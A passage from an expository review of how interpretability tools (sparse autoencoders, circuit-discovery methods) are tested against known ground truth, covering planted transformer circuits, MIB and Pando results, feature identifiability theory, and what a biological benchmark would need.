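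A failure may also be specific to one version of a method. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 features in their artificial data equally common, an autoencoder that limited the average number of active latents across a batch recovered only three of them. One that limited the number for each data point separately recovered 99.9%. Both had the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents. The first result alone would have suggested that sparse autoencoders can't solve even this simple problem.

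### Circuits planted in transformers

Our knowledge of biological circuits is provisional, and those circuits differ from language models. Researchers can avoid both problems by building a known circuit into a transformer. Tracr, an early tool for this, translates a short program into a transformer's weights. Researchers then know the program exactly, but the network is unlike a trained one because most of its weights and activations are zero and none of its features are in superposition.

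In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made 86 more realistic transformers, nearly all from Tracr programs. They assigned each step of a program to a component of a new transformer. During training, they ran the program and the transformer on two inputs, then copied the value of a step, and of its matching component, from one run into the other. They trained the transformer until both copies had the same effect on the output. They also copied components with no assigned step and penalized any change in the output, because these components could otherwise perform part of the computation undetected.

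Circuit-discovery results on these networks were more like those on normally trained networks than results on Tracr's networks were. But the correct circuit is certain only for the kind of input used in training, and components not assigned to it can still contribute a constant amount. As in flyvis, a tool that removes components completely could therefore report some that a tool replacing them with their average values would ignore.

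Mueller and colleagues included one network of this kind in MIB, along with four ordinary language models. For the ordinary models, they kept only a share $k$ of the connections, chosen by the tool, and replaced the signals in the rest with signals from a different input. They scored the remaining circuit $C_k$ by

$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

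Here $m$ measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer for the other input, $N$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection replaced. If circuits of every size behave like the whole model, the CMD is 0. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name.

| Method | AUROC on the planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD on GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | CMD on Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
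|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching scored best on GPT-2 Small but worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results were uneven because they used fewer examples, since the method is slow, and because it tests each connection separately. A method's success at reproducing one model's behaviour therefore did not guarantee that it would find the right connections in another.

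MIB also tests whether a tool can find a variable, such as the carry in addition. In 17 + 25, the ones digits sum to 12, so a 1 carries. If the researcher replaces the features for this carry with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Every method did poorly on this test, possibly because the models don't use a carry at all; nobody knows whether they do. Overall, on MIB's variables, sparse autoencoder latents did no better than individual units, and a method trained with the hypothesized variable did best.

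Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, in *Pando*, planted a decision rule instead of a circuit. They trained 720 copies of a language model with two billion parameters to answer yes or no according to rules that used one to four of ten facts, such as a car's price and colour. Another language model saw ten of a copy's decisions, along with the output of one interpretability tool, and wrote down the rule it inferred. A third applied that rule to the other 90 inputs. These are the results for copies with no training in explaining their decisions:

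| Help given | Decisions predicted correctly | $F_1$ for naming the right facts |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Relevance patching (RelP), based on gradients | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% |

On copies that Zhong and colleagues had trained to explain themselves truthfully, reading the start of a copy's explanation scored 81.8%, higher than any tool. Without this control, a tool can look useful even when asking the model would have worked as well.

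The sparse autoencoders came from a public collection made for the original model, so they may have lacked latents for the rules that Zhong and colleagues added later. This makes the result stronger evidence against using ready-made autoencoders in this way than against the method in general. Zhong and colleagues also don't claim that the copies compute their answers as a decision tree, so the benchmark can check which facts matter but not which components use them.

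### Sparse autoencoders on artificial data

Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that directly checking whether features match concepts requires ground truth. *SynthSAEBench* provides it for 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a broader one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The best autoencoders reached an average $F_1$ of about 0.88 for detecting when their matching features were active. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The two averages cover slightly different sets of features, but the classifiers' results show that the information needed to detect the features was present.

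The autoencoders that reconstructed the data best were poor at recovering features. They choose latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. When the features had to share fewer dimensions, they explained more of the variance but recovered the features less accurately. On a language model, where the true features aren't known, a researcher could have measured only the increase in explained variance.

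The autoencoders had only 4,096 latents, so none could represent all the features separately. *SynthSAEBench* treats this as realistic, since a language model probably has more features than any autoencoder has latents. It also acknowledges that real networks may contain unforeseen phenomena that the benchmark lacks.

That limitation, which Lindsay also raised, is the best argument for biological tests. A circuit such as the fly's motion detector contains surprises, but researchers are less certain how it works than they are with a planted circuit, and it looks less like a transformer. Planted circuits are better for testing whether a tool finds the right components of a transformer, while biological circuits are more useful for testing whether it can reveal a mechanism that nobody expected.

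### When the features have a unique answer

A feature-discovery method can't find the true features if the data are equally consistent with several sets. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which there is only one. They assume that the activity for a text $x$ is

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

where the columns of $A$ are the feature directions and $z(x)$ lists how active each feature is, with at most $K$ active at once. Any $2K$ directions must be clearly independent, so that none can stand in for a mixture of the others. Every group of $K$ features must also occur together in sufficiently varied amounts. Under these conditions, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity describes the activity exactly. A smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once.

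The fly's compass doesn't meet these conditions. In the eight-neuron example, the activity lies in a plane, where any three directions are linearly dependent. This is why rotating all the dictionary elements by the same angle gave an equally good answer. Even though biologists know the variable exactly, the data don't determine a unique set of sparse features.

Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary with too few latents should recover the most common features first, and that larger dictionaries should keep them. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. This suggests that features don't constantly break up as autoencoders grow, but a mistake could also persist across sizes. For example, autoencoders of any size may merge two features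 that always occur together.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) show that the active features can differ even when the dictionary is stable. If a dictionary contains directions for east, north and north-east, a point two steps east and one step north can be represented either as two steps east plus one step north, or as one step east plus one diagonal step. They argue that if repeated training runs disagree, the method can't be reliably recovering any ground truth. Researchers can check for such disagreement on a language model without knowing its features.

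*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that two recent studies of when sparse autoencoders recover features make specific assumptions about the data. Before applying these results to a language model, researchers would need evidence that its features satisfy those assumptions.

### What an intervention shows

As the two-lamp circuit showed, an ablation doesn't reveal what a component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* adds an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Other regions can function without input from this one, but losing it suddenly disturbs them.

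To identify a component's role, researchers need to predict what else should change and what should stay the same. In one experiment with mice, silencing one side of a brain area that prepares movements disturbed its activity only briefly. When the researchers silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. The comparison shows that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither result would have shown alone.

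### What an honest biological benchmark would need

The organizers would have to hide the answers, which is difficult when the circuits are well known. Anyone familiar with the crab literature knows which connection is absent, and a language model used as an analyst may have been trained on it too. Disguising the cells' names helps in a large network but not in a circuit with three units. It would be better to ask about facts that differ between individuals, such as where one bipolar cell's receptive field lies, and to withhold new recordings. MIB keeps a private test set for a similar reason.

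Each question should specify the level of description, such as synapses or signals in the worm, and the measurement, such as calcium or voltage in the fly. Questions about ablations should also specify what replaces the missing signal.

Every score needs controls. Besides random answers, these should include an untrained network, since even flyvis models with random parameters reproduced the cells' preferences for brightening or darkening. Chanin also included an ideal autoencoder that contained the true features, to check that good features would score well. Scores also need repeated runs, because when Chanin compared four similar autoencoders, a different one scored best on several common measures in each of three sets of training runs.

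The benchmark should measure recall as well as precision. The retina test left recall uncertain because nobody knew which of the unmatched cells were real inputs. The organizers could score recall only on parts of a circuit where the ground truth is complete, such as a block of tissue in which biologists have traced every relevant synapse.

A method can also find a feature but miss many of its occurrences. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested this by collecting texts that activated a latent and having a language model write similar ones. Of 1,347 latents that seemed easy to interpret, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts. People blindly rated a sample of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent and judged 79% indistinguishable from the originals, so poor imitations explain little of the problem. A biological version could test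 whether a latent for one heading is active every time the animal faces that way.

Where biologists know that different circuits can perform the same function, the scoring should accept several answers, although this also makes guessing easier. There are 210 ways to choose four components from ten, so a random choice has a 1 in 210 chance of being right if only one circuit is correct, but about a 1 in 10 chance if 20 are. The organizers should count every accepted circuit when they calculate the chance of a correct guess, and accept only circuits that also predict the results of interventions the analysts haven't seen.
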